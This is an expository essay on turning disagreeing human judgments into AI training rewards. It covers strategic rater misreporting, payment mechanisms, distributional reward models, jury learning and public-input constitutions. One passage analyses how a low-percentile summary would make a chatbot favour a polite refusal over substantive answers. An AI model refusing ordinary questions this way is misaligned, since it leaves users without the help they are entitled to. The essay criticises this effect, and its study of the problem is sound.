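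In the team's test on film rankings, a group that lied raised its favourite's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard reward learning, 1.2 points under Nash learning, and less than 0.1 points under a nearly proportional version of the team's own rule. Standard reward learning recommends a single film, so with an average gain of 6.1 points, most groups presumably gained nothing and a few changed the winner.

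### Paying for honesty

Economists often prevent lying with payments. Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. Suppose each of the 51 would pay 1 for P and 0.9 for N, and each of the 49 would pay 1 for N, 0.5 for D and nothing for P. N has the highest total. If the 51 pretend that N is worthless to them, P wins by 51 to 49 and they gain 5.1 in total. But the other group loses 49 when P replaces N, so the 51 would have to pay 49, which is more than they gain.

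Sun and colleagues prove that such payments also remove a group's incentive to overstate its size, and still work approximately when the developer measures preferences with some error. The payments are meant for groups such as hospitals or company departments that share the cost of training a model. Charging the public for moral influence would be harder to defend, because a rich group could pay more than a poorer group that felt just as strongly. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that financial incentives are often impractical.

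Other schemes pay the raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists two that work without an answer key. *Output agreement* pays raters for matching each other. Under *Bayesian truth serum*, raters also predict what others will say, and they earn a reward for answers that turn out more common than predicted. These schemes suit people who might otherwise be careless, but a rater who badly wants the model to say P can misreport and give up the bonus. Paying for agreement also encourages raters to guess the majority view, which hides the disagreement the developer needs to know about.

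*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that payment schemes typically assume a pool of contracted professionals. Much feedback comes instead from ordinary, unvetted users. The paper proposes filtering and weighting their choices using known differences in quality between models. This should catch carelessness, but a strategic user could judge ordinary answers sensibly and lie only about the care home.

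A developer could also search before launch for false reports that would benefit a rater. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe how researchers do this for auctions run by neural networks, by training the network to reduce the largest gain any bidder could get from a false bid. They warn that the search can miss the most beneficial lie, so a system may look strategyproof in training but fail when someone finds a lie the search missed.

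### Do real raters misreport?

The best evidence that people act strategically when training an AI comes from a bargaining game. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. Some participants learned that their decisions would train an AI.

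Participants who were training an AI held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, the sums were $1 to $6, and the change persisted after participants learned that they were no longer training anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool had already found, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, that people would give up money to make an AI fairer.

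So people do change their behaviour to influence an AI. But the participants weren't competing with other raters, and they may have been expressing a sincere view of fairness more strongly than usual. That behaviour is quite different from claiming to prefer D to N in order to defeat N. There seems to be no published case of paid raters misreporting to outvote one another, and the film experiment only simulated manipulation.

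Contractors also have less motive to manipulate the result than the theory assumes. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, and a rater who wants to keep the job has more reason to guess what the researchers want than to push their own views. The risk of manipulation is probably greater where anyone can give feedback and an organised group cares about the answer.

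Such a group would be hard to detect from its labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters can shift results in one direction without intending to, so a slant in the data doesn't prove strategy. A well-chosen false ranking also looks perfectly consistent. Someone who honestly thinks the move permissible and dislikes fence-sitting would rank P first, D second and N last, which is the same ranking the 51 would report.

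## What does a reward gain by keeping the spread of opinion?

Even if every rater is honest, a scalar reward doesn't show how much they disagree. Suppose 100 people score two answers to the care-home question from 1 to 10. N, which lays out both sides, gets a 4 from 25 people, a 5 from 50 and a 6 from 25. P, which calls the move permissible, gets a 9 from 50 people and a 1 from the other 50. Both answers average 5, so a reward equal to the average would be the same for both, although nobody minds N much and 50 people think P is terrible.

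A *distributional reward* gives each answer a spread of scores instead of one number. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.7 for answer N and 4 for answer P, so a developer who can see the spread can treat the two answers differently.

### Fitting a spread to ordinary comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed *distributional preference learning* in 2023 as a way to detect hidden context, meaning influences on raters' choices that are missing from a reward model's input. Their bell-curve version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, while their score-bin version outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of evenly spaced scores.

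Raters don't have to give scores for either version. In the bell-curve version, the chance that a rater prefers y to z is

Pr(y preferred to z) = Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(z)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic one. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the raters' actual choices come out as probable as possible. The score-bin version works in the same way, except that it draws a score for each answer from the bins and gives the win to the higher one, with half a win each for a tie.

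Comparing N with P can't reveal their spreads, because the formula gives 50% for any two answers with equal means, but comparing each with other answers can. Suppose a weak answer has a mean of 3 and a strong one has a mean of 7, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. N beats the weak answer 98% of the time and the strong one 2% of the time, while P beats them 69% and 31% of the time. An answer that often loses to weak rivals and often beats strong ones must have a wide spread.

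The bell curve still has the wrong shape for P because it peaks at 5, a score nobody gave. Score bins can put half the probability at 1 and half at 9.

### A test on two conflicting standards

The team tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The reward model couldn't see which standard applied. To measure the effect, the team calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers:

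r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the answers' means + average variance within an answer)

For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The score-bin version also dropped, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. These drops show that the models detected the conflict even though the data had no label for it.

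The next test used prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one harmful response. The team counted how often each reward was higher for the harmful response. They also tried replacing the mean with the 1st percentile, the score that only 1% of an answer's distribution falls below.

| Reward | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
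|---|---|---|
| Scalar, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score bins, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score bins, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Harmful answers that scored well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness had wide spreads, so using the low percentile reduced their reward. Part of that improvement only offset a loss, since the means of both distributional versions did worse than the ordinary scalar. The test is also unusually well suited to a cautious summary, because the "objectors" were raters the developer had told to look for harm. On the care-home question, nobody has established that the people who object to an answer are right.

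### Later models and data with several raters

HH-RLHF can't be used to test whether the spread matches disagreement between people about the same answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have several raters for each pair. The 2023 fitting method agreed with raters' choices only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, while ordinary Bradley–Terry models agreed 65 to 68% of the time. They also measured how often a model ranked a randomly drawn contested pair as more contested than a randomly drawn pair that raters agreed on. The 2023 method did so 55% and 57% of the time on the two datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

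The paper's own bell-curve model used more of the raters' feedback. It distinguished ties, slight preferences and strong ones, learned the share of raters who gave each response, and accounted for a rater's tendency to give similar answers similar scores. It matched the ordinary models' accuracy and raised detection of disagreement to 62% and 58%. A score-bin model trained directly on HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 65%. Using the gap between two scalar rewards to detect disagreement did slightly worse than guessing. The spread therefore carries information about disagreement, but it was still a weak detector.

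Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine the size of a spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the bell-curve formula changes none of its predictions. To solve this, they also ask whether each answer is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If 69% of people put P above 3 and 31% put it above 7, only one bell curve fits, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4.

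With these extra labels, models trained on HelpSteer3, another dataset with split votes, scored 80 to 84% on a standard test of reward models, compared with about 79% for both Bradley–Terry and the plain bell curve. But the labels came from existing reward models and judge models, not from raters. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger judge, and the fitted spread needn't match how people differ.

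*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a *diffusion reward model*, whose scores for an answer can form any number of clusters instead of following a bell curve. The model refines random noise into a score in ten steps, and repeats this to get 32 scores for each answer. This seems to matter because, in HelpSteer2's individual ratings, 24% of answers had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

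The team compared the model's spread with the raters' by measuring how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. On a scale from 0 to 4, the distance was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every answer. Even a perfect model would show some distance, because each answer had so few raters. The model produced separate clusters for 63% of the answers with polarised raters, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings were all within a point of each other, so anyone using it to find contested answers would get many false alarms.

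### Conflict, noise or indifference?

A 50–50 split between P and N can come from raters who waver, from two camps with firm opposing views, or from people who have no preference but are forced to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if each rater judges a pair once, anonymously and with no option to abstain, no method can tell these cases apart, however many raters take part.

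Distributional rewards don't solve this problem. They infer a spread from single comparisons by making assumptions about how scores vary, and that spread widens both when individual raters waver and when raters split into two firm camps.

Two changes to the data collection together solve the problem. One is to ask some raters the same question twice, as the kidney study did. Saravanan and colleagues code the two choices as +1 and −1 and define lasting disagreement as the variance, across raters, of each rater's average choice. This variance is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. In the kidney study's comparison that split 53–47, answers from two random people would differ about 50% of the time. If each person gave their usual answer 86% of the time, they would contradict themselves 24% of the time, so lasting disagreement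 would be about 0.52, out of a maximum of 1.

The other change is to let raters declare a tie and keep those ties in the data, which shows how many raters have no preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two models. Ties were most common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21%.

Adding a few more raters to each item is a poor substitute for keeping the spread of opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three raters per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could just mean that one rater misread the post.

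### Someone still has to choose the summary

Suppose the developer has a perfect distribution for every answer. Training still needs one number, so the developer has to summarise each distribution. Here are four ways to do it for the two answers at the start of this section:

| Summary | N | P | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 10th percentile | 4 | 1 | N |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 4.65 | 3 | N |
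| 90th percentile | 6 | 9 | P |

Choosing how to reduce the spread of opinion to one number is again the choice of a welfare function. Under the mean, one person's enthusiasm can make up for another's dismay. A low percentile is a softer version of the minimum and reflects only the people who like the answer least, while a high percentile reflects only those who like it most.

A low percentile can also block every substantive answer. Suppose 85 people give N an 8, but 15 dislike its neutrality and give it a 2. Everyone gives a polite refusal a 3. By the 10th percentile, the refusal wins 3 to 2, even though 85 people think N is far better. P and D, which take sides, score even lower. Almost any real answer to a contested moral question will displease a tenth of the public, so this summary lets the most displeased people veto it. It also rewards strategic scoring, since a group just over that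 size can defeat an answer by giving it a 1. Zhang and colleagues mention an extreme version, which is to refuse whenever anyone thinks that complying is unsafe.

Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation is gentler here. With a penalty of half a standard deviation, N keeps a score of about 6 and easily beats the refusal. But unusually high scores increase the penalty just as unusually low ones do. Suppose everyone gives an answer about college costs a 5. The developer adds a paragraph on grants for low-income students, which raises the score to 9 for the tenth of users who need it and changes nothing for the rest. The mean rises to 5.4 and the standard deviation to 1.2. With a penalty of 0.4 standard deviations, the answer's score falls from 5 to 4.92, so training would discourage a helpful paragraph that bothers nobody. A percentile avoids this problem because it never falls unless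 somebody's score does.

Wang and colleagues used a penalty of exactly this size when picking the best of several candidate answers. It beat the mean in every setting they report, but by at most 0.4 percentage points. The benchmarks measure whether the reward picks the answer marked as better, so they can't show which summary treats people fairly.

### Using the spread without averaging it away

Keeping the distribution at least makes the choice of summary explicit, whereas standard training leaves it to the Bradley–Terry loss. The developer can publish the summary and defend it. If critics object, the developer can change it and retrain the policy without collecting new judgments.

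The summary can also vary by topic. For a question about drug doses, a low percentile makes sense, because one objector among ten raters may have spotted a dangerous error. For a poem, the mean seems better, or even a high percentile, since a poem some people love may be worth more than one nobody minds. It is harder to choose a summary for the care-home question, because an objector may know a relevant fact or may simply want something else.

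A developer can also send contested cases to people instead of scoring them automatically. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this on WildBench, a benchmark of real users' prompts. They ranked the prompts by how divisive their score-bin model predicted the answers would be, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, the models' answers differed on whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's own judge model had always favoured the answer that complied. Another 8 prompts were open to several readings. So more than half of the flagged prompts raised a question that a person could usefully settle, though the team didn't report how many such prompts the ranking missed.

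Wang and colleagues let their reward model abstain on the 30% of decisions where the scores of the two answers overlapped most. Accuracy on the remaining helpfulness comparisons rose from 81% to 88%. But abstaining also raised accuracy on mathematics problems, from 51% to 57%, and people's values don't differ over those, so some of the spread must be the reward model's uncertainty. A reviewer who receives a flagged case still has to find out whether people disagree about it or the model can't judge it.

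When the dispute is real, the chatbot can present several views or combine them into one statement. Halpern and colleagues suggest both, among other options, for their sets of rewards. They warn that a seemingly neutral answer can contain a hidden slant, and that refusing too often makes a model less useful. In the example above, N is a seemingly neutral answer, and 15 people disliked it.

A separate spread for each answer also doesn't show whether the same people object every time. Suppose P and D each get a 9 from half the raters and a 1 from the other half. If the two answers have opposite supporters, a model that alternates between them gives everyone an average of 5. If the same 50 people dislike both because they don't want a chatbot to pass judgment on their family, alternating leaves them with a 1 every time. The spreads are identical in the two cases, so a developer needs a model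 of individual raters to tell them apart. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, and a developer could assemble its predictions into a panel.

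## What do juries and public panels offer instead of an average?

A distributional reward shows how many people object to an answer, but not who they are. If a model can predict how each rater would score an answer, the developer can choose whose scores count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) compares this to selecting a jury. The developer describes the people who should judge, and their predicted scores determine the result.

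### How jury learning works

Gordon and colleagues developed the method to detect toxic comments on social media. Their data came from 17,280 raters, who scored 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic) and reported their gender, race, politics and other traits. Each comment had only five raters and most raters had scored only 20 comments, so nearly all the possible ratings were missing. Film services face the same gap when they guess what a subscriber would enjoy, and the team adapted one of their methods:

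1. *Predict each rater.* A language model turns the comment into an embedding. The system also learns an embedding for each rater and for each group that raters belong to, and a network combines all of these into a predicted score. The group embeddings pool data from all members, while a rater's own embedding captures how that person differs from them.
2. *Fill the seats.* The developer specifies a composition, such as six women and six men, or picks individual raters.
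3. *Draw many juries.* The system draws 100 juries of real raters who fit the description and averages the predicted scores within each jury. (For a yes-or-no decision, each jury votes.)
4. *Report a verdict.* The verdict is the median of the 100 results, so a few badly predicted jurors can't swing it. The developer also sees how many juries came out the other way and how each juror voted.

The system can also search for the smallest change in the seats that would reverse the verdict.

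The team tested the predictions on 5,000 comments that the model hadn't seen:

| Information used | Average error for one rater |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and the individual rater | 0.61 |

Knowing a rater's groups accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The rest comes from knowing the individual.

The team also predicted the average score of 550 panels of ten raters. The error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for a standard model that predicts one score per comment, regardless of who is judging. Averaging cancels some of the errors in predicting individuals. If those errors were independent and followed a bell curve, averaging ten jurors would reduce the error from 0.61 to about 0.19. By this rough estimate, averaging ten predicted jurors reduces error about as much as averaging five independent ones would, whereas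 Kohli's nine judge models were equivalent to about two.

Xu and colleagues later compared jury learning with five other methods on five datasets. It was often second-best, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which came from the same collection of comments that Gordon's team had used. The way Xu's team split the data may explain this. Only 40% of the toxicity raters appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets, so the system often had no training data from the person whose rating it was predicting.

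As a shortcut, Xu and colleagues also asked language models to play jurors with given traits. On two of the five datasets, which covered politeness and how well doctors communicate, all four models predicted people's ratings less accurately than guessing the dataset's average every time. On the other three, the best model beat that guess. Developers who use simulated jurors should therefore first check their ratings against those of real people.

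### From a verdict to a reward

Gordon and colleagues tested their method only on toxicity, but a jury's average score for a chatbot's answer could serve directly as its reward. Suppose the raters include adult children who have arranged care for a parent and older people who may need care themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, the system predicts that the adult children would give P (the move is permissible) an 8 and N (both sides) a 6. It predicts that the older people would give P a 3 and N a 7. The rewards then depend on how the developer divides the twelve seats:

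| Seats for adult children | Seats for older people | Reward for P | Reward for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5.50 | **6.50** |
| 7 | 5 | 5.92 | **6.42** |
| 8 | 4 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| 9 | 3 | **6.75** | 6.25 |

If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, moving two seats, from seven to nine, changes the trained policy from giving N 99% of the time to giving P 99% of the time. The reward includes only the average, although the report of a verdict includes the dissent.

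With seven adult children on the twelve-person jury, the average favours N, but a majority vote would choose P because seven jurors prefer it. Whoever specifies a jury therefore still has to choose a welfare function. Averaging the jurors' scores produces a weighted sum, with each group's seats as its weight, and assumes that one juror's 8 means the same as another's.

The seats can also vary with the prompt. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a jury with six permanent seats and six that depend on the topic, where women fill the topic-dependent seats when a comment concerns sexual harassment. A developer could similarly reserve seats for older people when a question concerns their care.

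The team asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose a jury, and could analyse 16 of the results. The share of seats that moderators gave to people who weren't white was 2.9 times those people's share of the dataset. On average, the juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. Two random raters disagreed about these comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest. But some of the differences may arise because the standard classifier predicts less accurately than the jury system. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the dataset, using the same system for both, would have isolated the effect of the jury's composition.

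### Who gets a seat?

Reserving a seat for "a conservative" or "an older woman" suggests that such people think alike. Gordon and colleagues reply that their system fills each seat with an individual and shows where that person falls within the group. This is a good answer for the system's predictions, but the developer still usually picks jurors by group. In PluriHarms, raters' traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, so two juries with the same demographic make-up could easily disagree. For the care-home question, choosing jurors by experience or by their answers to earlier questions would probably be better, if the dataset records these.

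Small groups are harder to represent. When a group has few raters, the system must draw on other raters' data, which can erase what is distinctive about the group. In the toxicity test, the system did well on broad groups, with an average error of 0.65 for Black raters and 0.62 for Asian raters, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 under the standard model. Some narrower groups had too few raters for the system to fill seats from them, so the team had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seats. People with dementia, who have as much at stake in the care-home question as anyone, may not be among the raters at all.

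A developer who picks the jury and wants a particular verdict can search for the smallest change that would produce it, then alter those seats. Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could also use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries. They compare this to a challenge in a US court, where one side can object to the improper removal of a juror. Publication would certainly help, but users who object to a chatbot's jury have no equivalent of the court, which can reinstate a juror.

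Simulated jurors also can't hear new evidence or change each other's minds. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses predicted votes only to decide when to call in real people. It predicts how each moderator of a Reddit community would vote on a comment and recommends a panel when the moderators are likely to disagree.

The team simulated this with the same toxicity data. The model predicted individual votes correctly 82% of the time. One person decided each case first. If that decision went against the majority the model predicted, a second person voted, and a third broke any tie. Sending a third of the cases to panels made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, where people applied a real rule from a debating forum, 60% of cases had to go to panels to get a similar result.

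"Consistent" here means matching the majority of all the raters. Moderators want this when they enforce a rule they have already agreed on, but for the care-home question it would only deliver the majority's view more reliably. The moderators also worried about the extra work, and one doubted that consensus was always worth the effort. A developer with millions of training answers would have far more of this work, which is a reason to ask the public about general principles instead.

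### Asking the public about principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. Participants could also add their own statements, and they cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The voting platform, Polis, grouped people by how they voted. The team scored each statement by taking the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying those shares together.

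This rule favours statements that appeal across groups. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. If 90% of the large group and 30% of the small group support a statement, it has 78% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42.

The public's list of principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. The team trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias and did about as well on language and mathematics tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its released models. Named authors wrote the much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, rather than deriving it from a public vote.

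OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people judged answers instead of principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where the ideal answer was open to dispute. Three of the four answers represented different opinions about how to respond. Participants explained their rankings and wrote their own rubric criteria.

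To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the team had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the document. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while the gaps clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. (An average of 80% is compatible with the same fifth of people losing every time.)

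The team turned the gaps into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against people's explanations. The researcher's method picked up some things the automated one missed, such as the importance people attached to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but it can't handle many more participants.

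OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They had some reason to overrule participants, who had ranked answers to individual prompts without necessarily considering wider risks, such as large-scale political manipulation. But the team never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and OpenAI acknowledges that a largely automated process may not make the result legitimate enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) reported that the company was still investing in this kind of public input, but its own staff approve the final text.

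The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024, adds deliberation. Thousands of people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of five. Each member writes an opinion on a political question, and one language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, much as jury learning predicts its jurors' responses. The Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, uses the predicted rankings to choose a shortlist. The members then rank the shortlist themselves, criticise the winning statement, and vote again on revised versions.

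Participants preferred these statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The machine produces a statement for people to read and doesn't change how any model behaves. In 2026, researchers are using its rankings as data, as in the test of linear rewards by Nasipuri and colleagues. A developer could use the same procedure to write principles or rubric criteria, but five people who have talked for an hour may agree on something the rest of the public would reject.

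### Agreeing on norms instead of adding up preferences

A model can be trained toward an average of people's preferences or toward a norm that they could all accept. *Contractualism* is the family of moral theories on which principles get their authority from fair agreement among the people they affect. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies this idea to AI. He argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral principles.

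The argument against adding up preferences is that they can express different kinds of judgment. A rater who picks one response over another may be reporting a personal taste, a moral conviction or a view about how chatbots should behave. Adding up these choices treats them all as amounts of the same thing. It also requires a common scale, which people may not have even for their own values.

A norm for a particular role avoids some of this. Lawyers with opposite politics can agree on what a lawyer owes a client without agreeing on who should win. People who disagree about the care home might agree that an assistant used by millions of strangers should explain the considerations, correct factual mistakes and leave the decision to the family. A chatbot run by a religious charity could have a different role and give the charity's verdict. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise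 allows principles to vary with the practice and local customs.

This approach also considers the parent's objections, unlike a reward trained on users' reactions, because a contractualist has to ask whether the parent could reasonably reject the norm. Even if many users want help pressuring a parent to sign a contract, that isn't enough to justify the chatbot providing it.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on work with Geoff Keeling, Gabriel (2025) criticizes two common training targets, following people's intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". Gabriel argues that both are incomplete, because they give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that both rest on the wrong kind of justification. Gabriel and Keeling instead propose principles that come out of fair processes.

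### How far can agreement go?

The public-input projects suggest that people agree least on the questions where a developer most needs agreement. The scoring rule in Anthropic's project removed statements that put the common good before individual liberty, as well as statements that put liberty first, because the groups split over them. OpenAI found the most agreement on honesty and the least on disputed speech. A document containing only what everyone accepts might forbid a model to lie about care homes but leave open whether it should answer P or N.

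Contractualists can reply that people need to agree only on the assistant's role, not on the moral question. But N, the answer that lays out both sides, was itself one of the disputed answers. In the care-home profile, 51 of the 100 raters prefer P to N, and in the example with three equal camps, one camp likes N least. These people might accept neutrality as a fair rule for an adviser that also serves their opponents, even though they would rather hear a verdict. They could therefore respond differently when asked about the rule than when asked which answer they prefer. None of the three projects tested this directly.

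When no actual agreement exists, a developer could ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. Google DeepMind (2020) describes one version, the "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the adult child or the parent would have reason to protect both. But people may imagine different agreements, and a cautious chooser will protect the worst-off more than a bold one will. The developer then has to decide whose version to use.

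One problem with actual agreements is that they depend on bargaining power. Suppose negotiators for the two camps must settle how the chatbot will answer. The camp of 51 values P at 1 and N at 0.9, while the camp of 49 values N at 1 and P at 0. John Nash's bargaining rule picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get if the talks failed. If the chatbot would then refuse to answer, which both camps value at 0, the rule selects N every time. If it would keep answering P, any other deal would leave the camp of 51 worse off than no deal, so P stays.

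So whoever controls the fallback can control the outcome. That is normally the developer, who will release a model whether or not the public agrees. OpenAI said its reviewers were less likely to adopt public proposals about the rules with the highest authority. This may be sensible for rules against helping to build weapons, but it also means the public has the least influence on the rules that users can't override.

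Many contractualists would say that a deal reached this way isn't a fair agreement. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin suggest looking for principles through impartial deliberation, which is meant to keep such advantages out. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue, according to MINT's summary in *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, that crowdsourced judgments, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to make a morally controversial answer politically legitimate when people reasonably disagree about it.

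Even a fair agreement has to become a training signal. A norm such as "Lay out the considerations fairly" doesn't assign a number to an answer, so raters or a judge model must use their own judgment to decide how well each answer complies. In OpenAI's study, for example, the Model Spec left so much open that the ranking depended partly on which model applied it, and that model had already learned from people's preferences. If two agreed norms conflict, somebody must also give them weights or an order of priority.

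But the raters now face a narrower question, such as whether an answer leaves out the parent's main objection to moving. They can be right or wrong about this, so pooling their judgments can correct individual errors, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. When the 51 and the 49 choose between P and N, neither side is making a mistake, because they want different things. The raters will still disagree about borderline cases, such as how much space an answer should give to an objection that most of them think is weak.
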